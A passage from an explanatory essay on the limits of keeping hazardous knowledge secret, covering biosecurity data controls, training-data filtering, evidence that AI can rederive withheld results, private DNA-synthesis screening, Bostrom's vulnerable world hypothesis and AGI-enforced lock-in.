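*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the most hazardous data before any developer can train on them, using five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover data on viruses, ranked by how much the data might help a model predict or design something more dangerous. Controls increase from usage logs at level 1 to identity checks, approval of each use and, at level 4, screening in advance.

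For the top two levels, scientists would run their programs in secure computing environments instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in several countries already use patient records this way, though not to train large AI models.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the American rules, which would also cover scientists without government funding. Researchers would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

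Several of the same researchers made the case in Bloomfield, Black and colleagues' *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier and more general call for data controls, made after a conference in 2025, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. One signatory, Jaime Yassif of the security organisation NTI, supports managed access to this kind of data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar tiered system for the models themselves.

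*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of what AI models refuse, recommends that developers remove the most sensitive material from training data and let verified scientists use models to discuss a less sensitive category. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically introduced such checks for biosecurity.

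The main objection is that restrictions would slow useful research. Scientists raised this objection about genome data at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Seeking Security* (2004). Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports a concern that badly designed safeguards would hurt researchers with few resources, who depend on open software to study disease. The *Science* article raises part of the same concern, asking governments not to exclude researchers from "less wealthy institutions or nations" (quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists*, 2026).

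The exemption for outbreaks answers some of this criticism, but it would require a quick decision, and data released in an emergency would stay public afterwards. The plan also does not restrict existing data, so its benefits would grow slowly. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues accept that it can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They concede that they would have to revise it if models could acquire the same abilities from less sensitive data.

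### One unfiltered model is enough

Filtering costs the developer little, and of the safeguards for language models, it is the most likely to keep working after a model's weights are released. But a person looking for hazardous information can choose among models, so the protection depends on the least careful developer. If ten developers release equally capable open-weight models, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of filtering well, the chance that all ten do so is only 11 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and here one failure is permanent because nobody can recall the copies.

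O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said exactly what their filters removed or how well they worked. So outsiders could not tell how many models had effective filters. A public standard with independent tests would make it easier to see which developers were falling behind, though a developer could still ignore the standard.

Filtering is more useful for the newest and most capable models than for ordinary ones, because unfiltered models of modest ability are already public. If only a few developers can build a model that explains difficult science much better than other models do, their filters can delay the spread of that ability until another developer catches up. O'Brien and colleagues put the usual gap between closed and open-weight models at six to twelve months. Filtering a leading closed model may therefore delay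 the spread by less than a year unless the developers of open-weight models also filter theirs.

Filtering works best on exact details that appear in few documents and that users cannot easily obtain elsewhere. It is much less effective for an idea that a user can type in one sentence, and it cannot remove an unpublished result that a model might work out for itself.

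## Whether AI can rederive what was withheld

A developer can keep a hazardous result out of a model's training data and still find that the model works it out. If AI systems become good at this, a laboratory that withholds a result gains only the time until somebody asks a capable system the right question. The argument that AI will end lasting containment in this way needs four premises:

- The withheld result follows from public knowledge.
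- An AI system can find the path from that knowledge to the result.
- Enough people have such a system, including some who would publish or misuse what it finds.
- They can confirm and use the result without a scarce experiment or material.

All four premises have to be true of the same secret. Someone who gives each an independent 80 percent chance should give the conclusion only 41 percent. Some secrets, such as random passwords, are safe from rederivation because they don't follow from anything else. A theorem follows from axioms that every mathematician knows. Most hazardous knowledge lies between the two, since it depends partly on reasoning and partly on measurements that somebody has to make.

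### An unpublished result in two days

The best-known evidence that AI can find such a path comes from Google's Co-Scientist. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which runs several copies of the Gemini 2.0 model with different tasks. After a scientist enters a research goal, some copies search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs, ranks them much as chess federations rank players, rewrites the leading ones and repeats the comparisons.

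José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered but not published. Certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside a protein shell, which needs a tail to get its contents into a new cell. The scientists wanted to know how the same pieces had reached many species of bacteria. After about ten years, they had found that the pieces take tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and can therefore enter various hosts. Co-Scientist took two days to produce its hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked one matched the mechanism the scientists had confirmed in the laboratory.

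The ten years included the experiments that proved the answer, and Co-Scientist did none, so comparing them with its two days is misleading. It also produced other plausible hypotheses. The researchers examined the top five, and some opened new lines of work in their laboratories, but an outsider with the same list would not have known which one was right. Penadés and Costa had also chosen a question they knew had a good answer, and both co-wrote the paper that introduced the system.

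Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate parts, and that the system had put them together. His own group had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, so the missing step was fairly short. This makes the result less impressive as science but more worrying for secrecy, because a laboratory that withholds one dangerous finding has often published the work that led up to it. A system that can search the whole literature is well placed to supply the missing step.

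A later paper on Co-Scientist appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The system has also proposed existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia and new treatment targets for liver scarring. Some of these proposals worked in tests on cells and miniature liver tissue. Nobody knew those answers beforehand, so they are better evidence that Co-Scientist can find something new. However, they were only suggestions until a laboratory tested them.

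### Proofs that anyone can check

AI has progressed quickly in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, according to Bengio and colleagues. A year later, AI models were contributing to famous research problems. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results that appeared while the paper was in progress. In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then announced a construction in which a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, breaks down after a finite time.

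The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if a map meets a certain condition at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. Mathematicians had failed for 87 years to prove this or find an exception. But a computer can quickly check a proposed exception by confirming that the map meets the condition and that two different inputs give the same output. Checking a long proof, such as one about fluid flow, takes far more work but still requires no special equipment or materials.

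Both problems were famous, so everyone knew what to ask, whereas a secret theorem has no public statement for anyone to prove. But people with the same practical need tend to ask the same question, as GCHQ and the American cryptographers did, so the lack of a public statement protects a theorem less than one might expect. Software flaws are also easy to confirm, because anyone who suspects one can run the program and see whether it fails.

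### Models that know only the past

A cleaner test, known as the Einstein test, would be to give an AI system only what people knew before a great discovery and see whether it could make the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In a detailed version, experts would also supply the result of any experiment the system asked for that scientists of the period could have carried out, so the system would not have to succeed by reasoning alone.

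Several groups have trained models on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a cut-off of 1930. It suggests testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines in Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, according to his model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens.

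These models are too small for their failures to mean much. Luo and colleagues gave all three multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25 percent. Talkie got 56 percent right, the 1913 model 43 percent and GPT-1900 37 percent, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 77 percent. The questions assume modern language and knowledge, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage. But a model that struggles with school science is unlikely to derive relativity. Hla has said that his model occasionally stated a correct idea, such as that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but he thought it was too small for serious reasoning.

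Successes are also hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets into the training text. A single modern preface to an old physics book could reveal the answer. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie could identify the American president of 1936. Hla acknowledges in another of his model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that his standard model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he also trained a version without it.

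The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports that Talkie's developers expect to collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. They think this would be enough to train a larger model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. If that model derived relativity from clean data, it would be strong evidence that AI can rederive withheld knowledge. Even if it failed, today's much more capable systems might still succeed.

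### Reasoning or memory

Researchers can also separate reasoning from memory by disguising the historical theories they show a model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model compared pairs of rival theories. It had to pick the one that reinterpreted an existing theory, making the same predictions with less machinery. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. The model chose correctly in 87 percent of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but scored 48 percent, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced every name with a neutral label. Even with the labels, it got the relativity pair right every time, apparently because it recognised the formula.

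The paper attributes the drop to the model recalling history instead of judging the theories. But the researchers had constructed two of the five pairs as controls, and these had no famous history to recall. The model's score on them fell from 83 to 25 percent, a steeper drop than on the historical pairs. Replacing the names therefore seems to have confused the model as well as hidden the history. The test shows that a correct answer can come from memory, but it is weak evidence that larger models cannot reason their way to one.

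*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach the same solution as published research. Models received only the problems from 1,214 papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference and had no internet access. For 74 percent of the problems, the best combination of models proposed a solution that an AI judge considered workable, but its solution matched the published one for only 19 percent. In a separate study, 20 researchers compared solutions to newer problems without knowing which came from a model. When they had a preference, they judged the model's solution better at solving the problem 73.5 percent of the time. However, nobody built or tested the solutions, and some of the 2025 papers may have been public before the models' training ended.

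The higher figure matters more for secrecy when any working method would be dangerous, and the lower one matters more when the danger lies in a particular result. Repeated attempts could raise the lower figure. If each had an independent 19 percent chance of matching the withheld result, ten attempts would have an 88 percent chance of including it, but attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. One of the published papers described a way to speed up AI agents with a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before it is clear whether those steps will be needed. Both models that Mishra and colleagues examined on this problem missed the idea and suggested more conventional improvements. A secret that depends on a connection between distant fields may therefore be safer, at least from models like these.

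Uzunoglu and colleagues looked for the source of this ability in the training data. They define the monofact rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents. A high rate suggests that the data cover only part of a subject. A model trained on such data tends to produce more statements that don't appear in the data, some of them discoveries and others errors. If a share *γ* of its plausible new statements is true, the model makes *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for each error. That is one discovery per error when *γ* is 50 percent, and one for every nine errors when *γ* is 10 percent.

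To test this, they trained two open-weight models on known materials and varied the share of examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. They then asked the models for the exact formulas of materials added to a public database later. The models recovered more formulas as that share rose, and a genetics task showed the same pattern. In a further check on one model, errors rose along with discoveries. A model trained only on genetics did far worse at finding materials. This is mildly encouraging for data filtering, because a model that has learned little about a hazardous subject may also be poor at making discoveries in it.

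Somebody still has to separate the AI's discoveries from its errors, and automatic tests can fail at this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a simplified model that represents every state of a physical system as zero. The model contains no information, but it passed a standard test on 124 of 129 systems because it predicts its own future perfectly. A researcher who knows the subject would reject it at once, but someone using AI because they lack that knowledge might not.

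### Who has such systems

The model that did best in AInstein is open-weight, so anyone can download it. The strongest systems are harder to get, but access to them is widening. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the company planned to start offering Co-Scientist to individual researchers within weeks of the *Nature* paper. It had tested the system for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects and added programs that flag unethical research goals.

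Those programs protect only Google's own service. Gottweis and colleagues published the general design of Co-Scientist, which gets its results from how it organises copies of an existing model, without extra training. Other developers can apply the same approach to other models. Hardly any of their users will want to cause mass harm, but containment can fail even if only one does, or if an honest user publishes the result without recognising the danger. An adversary must also know what to ask, but a system that reads the whole literature might help with that too, by finding a gap like the one that alerted Flyorov.

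### From an answer to a working result

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work. It gave 153 novices a series of biological tasks. Four of the 77 who could use AI models from mid-2025 completed the series (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). With so few completions, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit from AI. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with AI raising the completion rate by about six percentage points, which would nearly double it.

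AI helped novices much more when they only had to work at a computer. In another 2026 study, people with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as people with only the internet. Someone can therefore get much better at answering questions about laboratory work without getting noticeably better at doing it, as one would expect if much of the skill is tacit. But the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

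Machines may take over some of the manual work. In 2004 a robot was choosing and running genetics experiments. Gottweis and colleagues describe a later system, built by Daniil Boiko and colleagues, in which GPT-4 planned chemical experiments and controlled the equipment. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. So far, such laboratories mostly repeat standard procedures with materials that people supply, and their operators can find out who is ordering the work and why.

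An AI doing research would also have to learn from experiments, including misleading ones. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a game in which AI agents chose a topic, proposed a study, received its result and eventually drew conclusions. The best model scored about 0.30 for its conclusions, and all of the models explored fewer than 40 percent of the topics. The agents were sometimes given false results. Many models did no better than guessing when they judged such results in isolation, and some did worse in the middle of the game. Scores were also lower on papers published after the models' training ended, so some of their apparent skill was probably memory. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

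### How much can follow from little

A far more capable system might need fewer experiments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered controlling such a system by keeping it ignorant, and doubted that this would work. He thought it might learn a good deal by examining its own code and circuits, and might deduce what the world is probably like by working out the consequences of different possible laws of physics. If he is right, hiding one paper from a system that has read all the others would achieve very little.

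The usual reply is that we can work out by logic which worlds are possible, but we need observation to learn which one we live in. The history of physics gives some support to both views. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists four ideas in modern particle physics that physicists proposed to keep a theory consistent, rather than to explain a puzzling measurement. Each correctly predicted a particle, and experimenters used the reasoning about the Higgs boson to decide what to build. But experiments confirmed these predictions only years or decades later.

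The wartime work on carbon shows why confirmation matters. German scientists had Heisenberg's accurate prediction, but when Bothe's measurement contradicted it, they could not tell that the prediction was correct.

An attacker may accept less certainty than a scientist would. A system that narrows 20 plausible candidates to three spares the attacker most of the testing, much as a public warning can, even though it doesn't prove that any of the three works. The attacker would still have to test those three, which requires a laboratory.

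### Ten times as many searchers

Nobody has measured how much AI raises the rate of rediscovery, but the survival formula shows what an increase would do. Suppose a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking each year and a 0.1 percent chance of independent rediscovery. If AI lets ten times as many people search for it, the risk of rediscovery rises to about 1 percent a year. If each searcher also becomes ten times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to about 10 percent.

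| Effect of AI | Yearly failure rate | Time for which the secret has an even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | About 350 years | 82% |
| Ten times as many searchers | 1.1% | About 63 years | 33% |
| Ten times as many searchers, each ten times as likely to succeed | 10.1% | About 7 years | Less than 0.01% |

The effect is much smaller if the searchers need a laboratory. Suppose 1,000 equipped groups are already working on related problems and AI adds 9,000 searchers, but only one in 20 of the newcomers has the right equipment. The number able to finish the work then rises from 1,000 to 1,450, and the secret's chance of lasting a century falls only from 82 to 78 percent.

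The formula also assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently, but everyone who uses the same model shares its blind spots. Adding a million users may make little difference if the model cannot derive a result, whereas a new model that can derive it makes the result available to all its users. In that case, the number of model generations matters more than the number of users. If each new generation has a 5 percent chance of being the first that can derive a particular secret, the secret has a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 generations, or ten years at two generations a year. The next model could still derive a secret that people have failed to rediscover for half a century, because those failures are evidence only about human searchers.

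### Mathematics, simulated design and biology

The case that AI can rederive withheld knowledge is strongest in mathematics and software, where anyone can obtain the starting material and check the answer. An agency that holds a secret way of breaking a cipher should expect someone else to find it with AI, possibly within a few years. It would be unwise to build anything that is safe only while nobody else finds it. AI cannot derive random keys from public knowledge, but it may find a flaw in the method that generates or uses them.

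Whether AI can rederive a design that people develop by simulation depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. An AI system can compare thousands of candidate materials or devices on a computer, and an attacker needs only one that works. But errors in the simulation carry over to the design. Even American weapons designers, who had decades of test results, could not rely on their programs alone. Withholding a finished design will probably gain less time than it used to, but more time may be gained by withholding the test data that make a simulation accurate, because the data are extensive and exact and come from experiments that few organisations can afford to repeat.

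In experimental biology, AI is likely to rederive withheld ideas sooner than working methods. Co-Scientist has already found one unpublished mechanism from scattered papers, so a biologist who withholds only an insight after publishing the related work should not count on keeping it secret for many years. Turning an insight into a result still takes living material, equipment and practical skill, and the one randomised trial found no clear sign that AI supplied that skill. These barriers could weaken quickly if automated laboratories accept work from people they have not checked. Protection would then depend more on whom those laboratories and their suppliers agree to serve than on what scientists publish.

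## What containment without end would require

A secret with the same small chance of getting out every year is certain to get out eventually. It can stay secret forever only if that chance keeps falling, and falls fast enough. AI is likely to raise the chance for many secrets.

### How fast the risk has to fall

When the yearly rate varies but stays small, the chance that the secret never gets out is close to exp(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the rates for all future years. The secret has some chance of lasting for ever if *S* is finite, but none if the sum grows without limit.

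Suppose the yearly risk that a secret gets out starts at 1 percent and falls by 2 percent of its value each year. The yearly risks then add up to 0.5 (0.01/0.02), which gives the secret about a 61 percent chance of lasting forever. Most of the risk comes early, so a secret that survives its first century has about a 94 percent chance of never getting out. But if the yearly risk never drops below 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is at most about 0.005 percent.

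The yearly chance that a secret gets out can also fall too slowly for it to be kept forever. If the chance is one in 100 in the first year, one in 200 in the second, one in 300 in the third and so on, the sum of these chances grows without limit and the secret will eventually get out. Yet it has an even chance of lasting about 10<sup>30</sup> years, which should be long enough for any practical purpose.

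Nobody could tell from experience whether a rate was falling fast enough. In the 61 percent example, the rate has to fall to about one in 2.4 million by the 500th year. But a secret with a constant rate of 0.1 percent is just as likely to survive those 500 years, so its survival would not show whether the rate had fallen or stayed constant.

### What could bring the rate down

The rate of discovery would approach zero if people stopped looking for the secret, if nobody had the tools to find it, or if a guard stopped every attempt.

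People may lose interest in an obsolete technique, but a ban can make them curious. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a scenario in which Szilard found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In that scenario, if the government had closed the physics departments to protect the secret, the dismissed students would have tried to guess what the danger was, and some would have guessed correctly.

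Taking away the tools is no easier, because the computers and instruments that someone might use to uncover a secret also have many ordinary uses. Bostrom would welcome uranium enrichment becoming harder, but doubts that anyone can make a chosen technology go backwards. The remaining option is to guard the secret.

### The guard's list

A guard has to recognise what is forbidden, so someone has to keep a list of it. The list is hazardous because it shows a reader what experts fear most. A vaguer list reveals less but blocks more harmless work. Its keepers also have to train successors. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, four in a million per person per year, a list kept by a permanent staff of 20 has a 45 percent chance of staying secret for 10,000 years and no chance of staying secret for ever.

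Companies that make DNA to order already use such lists. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), they compare each order with known sequences from pathogens and toxins, and people review suspicious orders. But adding a newly discovered threat to a widely shared list would reveal that experts found the threat credible.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which checks orders without showing the companies the list of hazardous sequences. It cuts each order into short pieces, encodes them, and looks for matches in a database of hazardous sequences encoded the same way, so the database contains no readable sequences. The encoding requires a secret key, which the developers divided among several servers so that none has all of it. The company's software disguises each piece before sending it, so the order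 is hidden from the servers too. The servers also limit how many pieces anyone can check, because otherwise someone could work out the list by trying every possibility.

In a trial on orders from the United States, Europe and China, the SecureDNA system refused about 0.4 percent of genes, all closely related to a listed hazard. Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" knows the full list, but *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a curator who sees the sequences. The design therefore greatly reduces the number of people who can read the list, but perhaps not to zero. Sherman and colleagues also found weaknesses that affected the list's secrecy, and a later version of the software fixed the flaw in how its parts identify one another.

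The system's developers said that keeping its database secret matters mainly for the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. In 2024 every entry was already public, so the system had not yet had to protect a real secret. If someone steals the coded list, its contents stay secret only until someone breaks the code.

Baum and colleagues expect screening to prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years, but they think advances in protein design will gradually weaken it. According to *CRC-Screen*'s summary of a 2025 *Science* paper by Wittmann and colleagues, AI-designed proteins can keep their function while differing enough from known ones to escape a similarity search. As technology improves, safeguards have to improve too just to keep their failure rate constant.

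Wittmann and colleagues had a result that was useful to both defenders and attackers, so they published it under managed access, in which the paper is public but researchers have to apply for the sensitive material. SecureDNA uses a similar approach for DNA itself. A biosafety officer approves the organisms a laboratory may work with, and the laboratory's members prove their identity when they order DNA.

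Managed access lets defenders use the information, but every approved reader adds a little risk. If ten people gain access each year and each remembers the secret for 30 years, about 300 people know it at any time. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the secret has an 89 percent chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

### Policing the whole world

Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because it cannot prevent rediscovery. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently.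 He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom argues for global policing by ruling out the alternatives. If one person could cause mass destruction with common materials, restricting those materials would fail. Punishment would not deter people willing to die. Persuasion would have to reach nearly everyone. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because very few of them may be enough to do it. Every state would therefore have to catch people while they were still preparing, and a world authority would have to be able to compel states that refused.

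Bostrom describes one form this could take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI software watches for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

Permanent containment would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a population of eight billion includes about 8,000 people who would. Even if the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would succeed. To keep the chance of a single success below 1 percent, the police could miss no more than about one in 800,000. The monitors would also need to know which preparations to look for, so the guard's list would have to exist in some form in every country.

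Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect a despot from rebellion or let a majority suppress unpopular ways of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try something better. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He leaves open whether these protections would work and whether the system would be desirable overall.

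A state might refuse to take part because its constitution protects privacy, and forcing it to join could start a war. Surveillance of citizens does little to stop governments from developing weapons themselves. A ban on hazardous research might also leave doctors unable to prepare for a natural pathogen similar to the forbidden one.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument is strong if a black ball exists, but much weaker as a reason to build the system before anyone has seen one. Bostrom replies that the warning might come only hours or days before the danger, too late to start building. A state could build the system and leave it mostly unused, though he accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

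### A guard that does not change

Human institutions rarely keep the same purpose for thousands of years, because officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules or stop caring about them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human mental work, could remove this limit. They think AGI would make it feasible to perfectly preserve detailed statements of many kinds of values or goals. Institutions built on AGI could then, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

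Computers can preserve text far more reliably than people can. Suppose an institution keeps 15 copies of its instructions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of damage every year, and repairs them annually to match the majority. The chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is less than one in a trillion. But this protects only the wording. Every copy contains any mistake in the original, and identical AI systems may all misinterpret an instruction in the same way when circumstances change.

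Holden Karnofsky had suggested that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied a much fuller argument, but nobody has built an institution of this kind or shown that an AI system would keep its goals for even a century.

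If it worked, such an AI could be the guard that containment needs. It could keep the list without any human reading it, which would remove the risk from staff turnover. But it would also have to recognise hazards that were unknown when the list began, so it would need to follow dangerous research closely or do some itself. One system would then hold a great deal of hazardous knowledge, and anyone who took control of the system could get all that knowledge at once.

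People would also have to decide whether later generations could change the rules. If they can, and each 30-year generation has a 1 percent chance of wrongly releasing a secret, the secret has about a 3.5 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If nobody can change the rules, the secret may last much longer, but any mistake in them would also be permanent. A ban on a technique might prevent a cure that nobody foresaw, and open criticism, the usual way of correcting scientific errors, could not reverse the ban.

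The founders would also gain lasting power over people who had no say in the institution's goals. Rival states would have good reason to resist or build their own version first. To last, the institution would have to win their agreement or be strong enough to defeat them, so it would face the same political obstacle as Bostrom's world authority.

### Protection after the secret is out

Once dangerous knowledge is public, governments can still control the materials and equipment needed to use it, detect attempts to use it, and develop defences. If one of these measures fails, governments can restore it, but they cannot make published knowledge secret again.

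| Protection | How long it can work | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Until someone leaks or rediscovers the knowledge | Usually permanent |
| Control of materials and equipment | While something essential stays scarce or easy to monitor | Governments can tighten controls, but may not recover what people already have |
| Detection | While people maintain it and attackers leave signs in time | Operators can improve it |
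| Defence | While it works against new versions of the threat | Developers can update it |

Whether a safeguard can be restored after it fails makes a large difference over long periods. Suppose a control on materials has a 1 percent chance of lapsing each year and takes five years to restore. It will be in force about 95 percent of the time. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent in each year the control is not in force, and zero otherwise, the chance of an attack within a millennium is about 38 percent. If the only protection is a secret with the same failure rate, an attack within a millennium is practically certain, because the secret cannot be restored once it is lost.

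Material controls last longest when a weapon needs a rare material that takes a large plant to make, as nuclear weapons do. They would have been useless against Szilard's imaginary bomb of glass, metal and a battery. Biology is becoming harder to control this way. Baum and colleagues report that the price of made-to-order DNA fell more than a thousandfold in just over two decades, halving about every two years. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

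AI may make these controls more important. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as scientific ideas become almost free, progress will depend more on scarce laboratories, materials and money for testing. A government may be able to slow a dangerous project through its suppliers even if an AI system provided the idea. But scarcity lasts longer in some fields than in others. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years.

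Detection is useful even when the hazard is unknown, because monitoring for outbreaks can reveal a natural disease as well as an attack. But it only gives people more time, and they still need a way to respond. Detection may also depend on some secrecy, as DNA screening does when its list includes a new threat.

Defence could last longest, because it does not require anyone to stay ignorant. A way to clean the air in buildings could protect people from many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified, and publishing it would help it spread. A vaccine against one virus is more likely to stop working if the virus changes. Bostrom wants researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the defence arrives first. For some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, no adequate defence may be possible. In those cases, controlling materials has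 the best chance of lasting, provided that the essential material stays hard to make.
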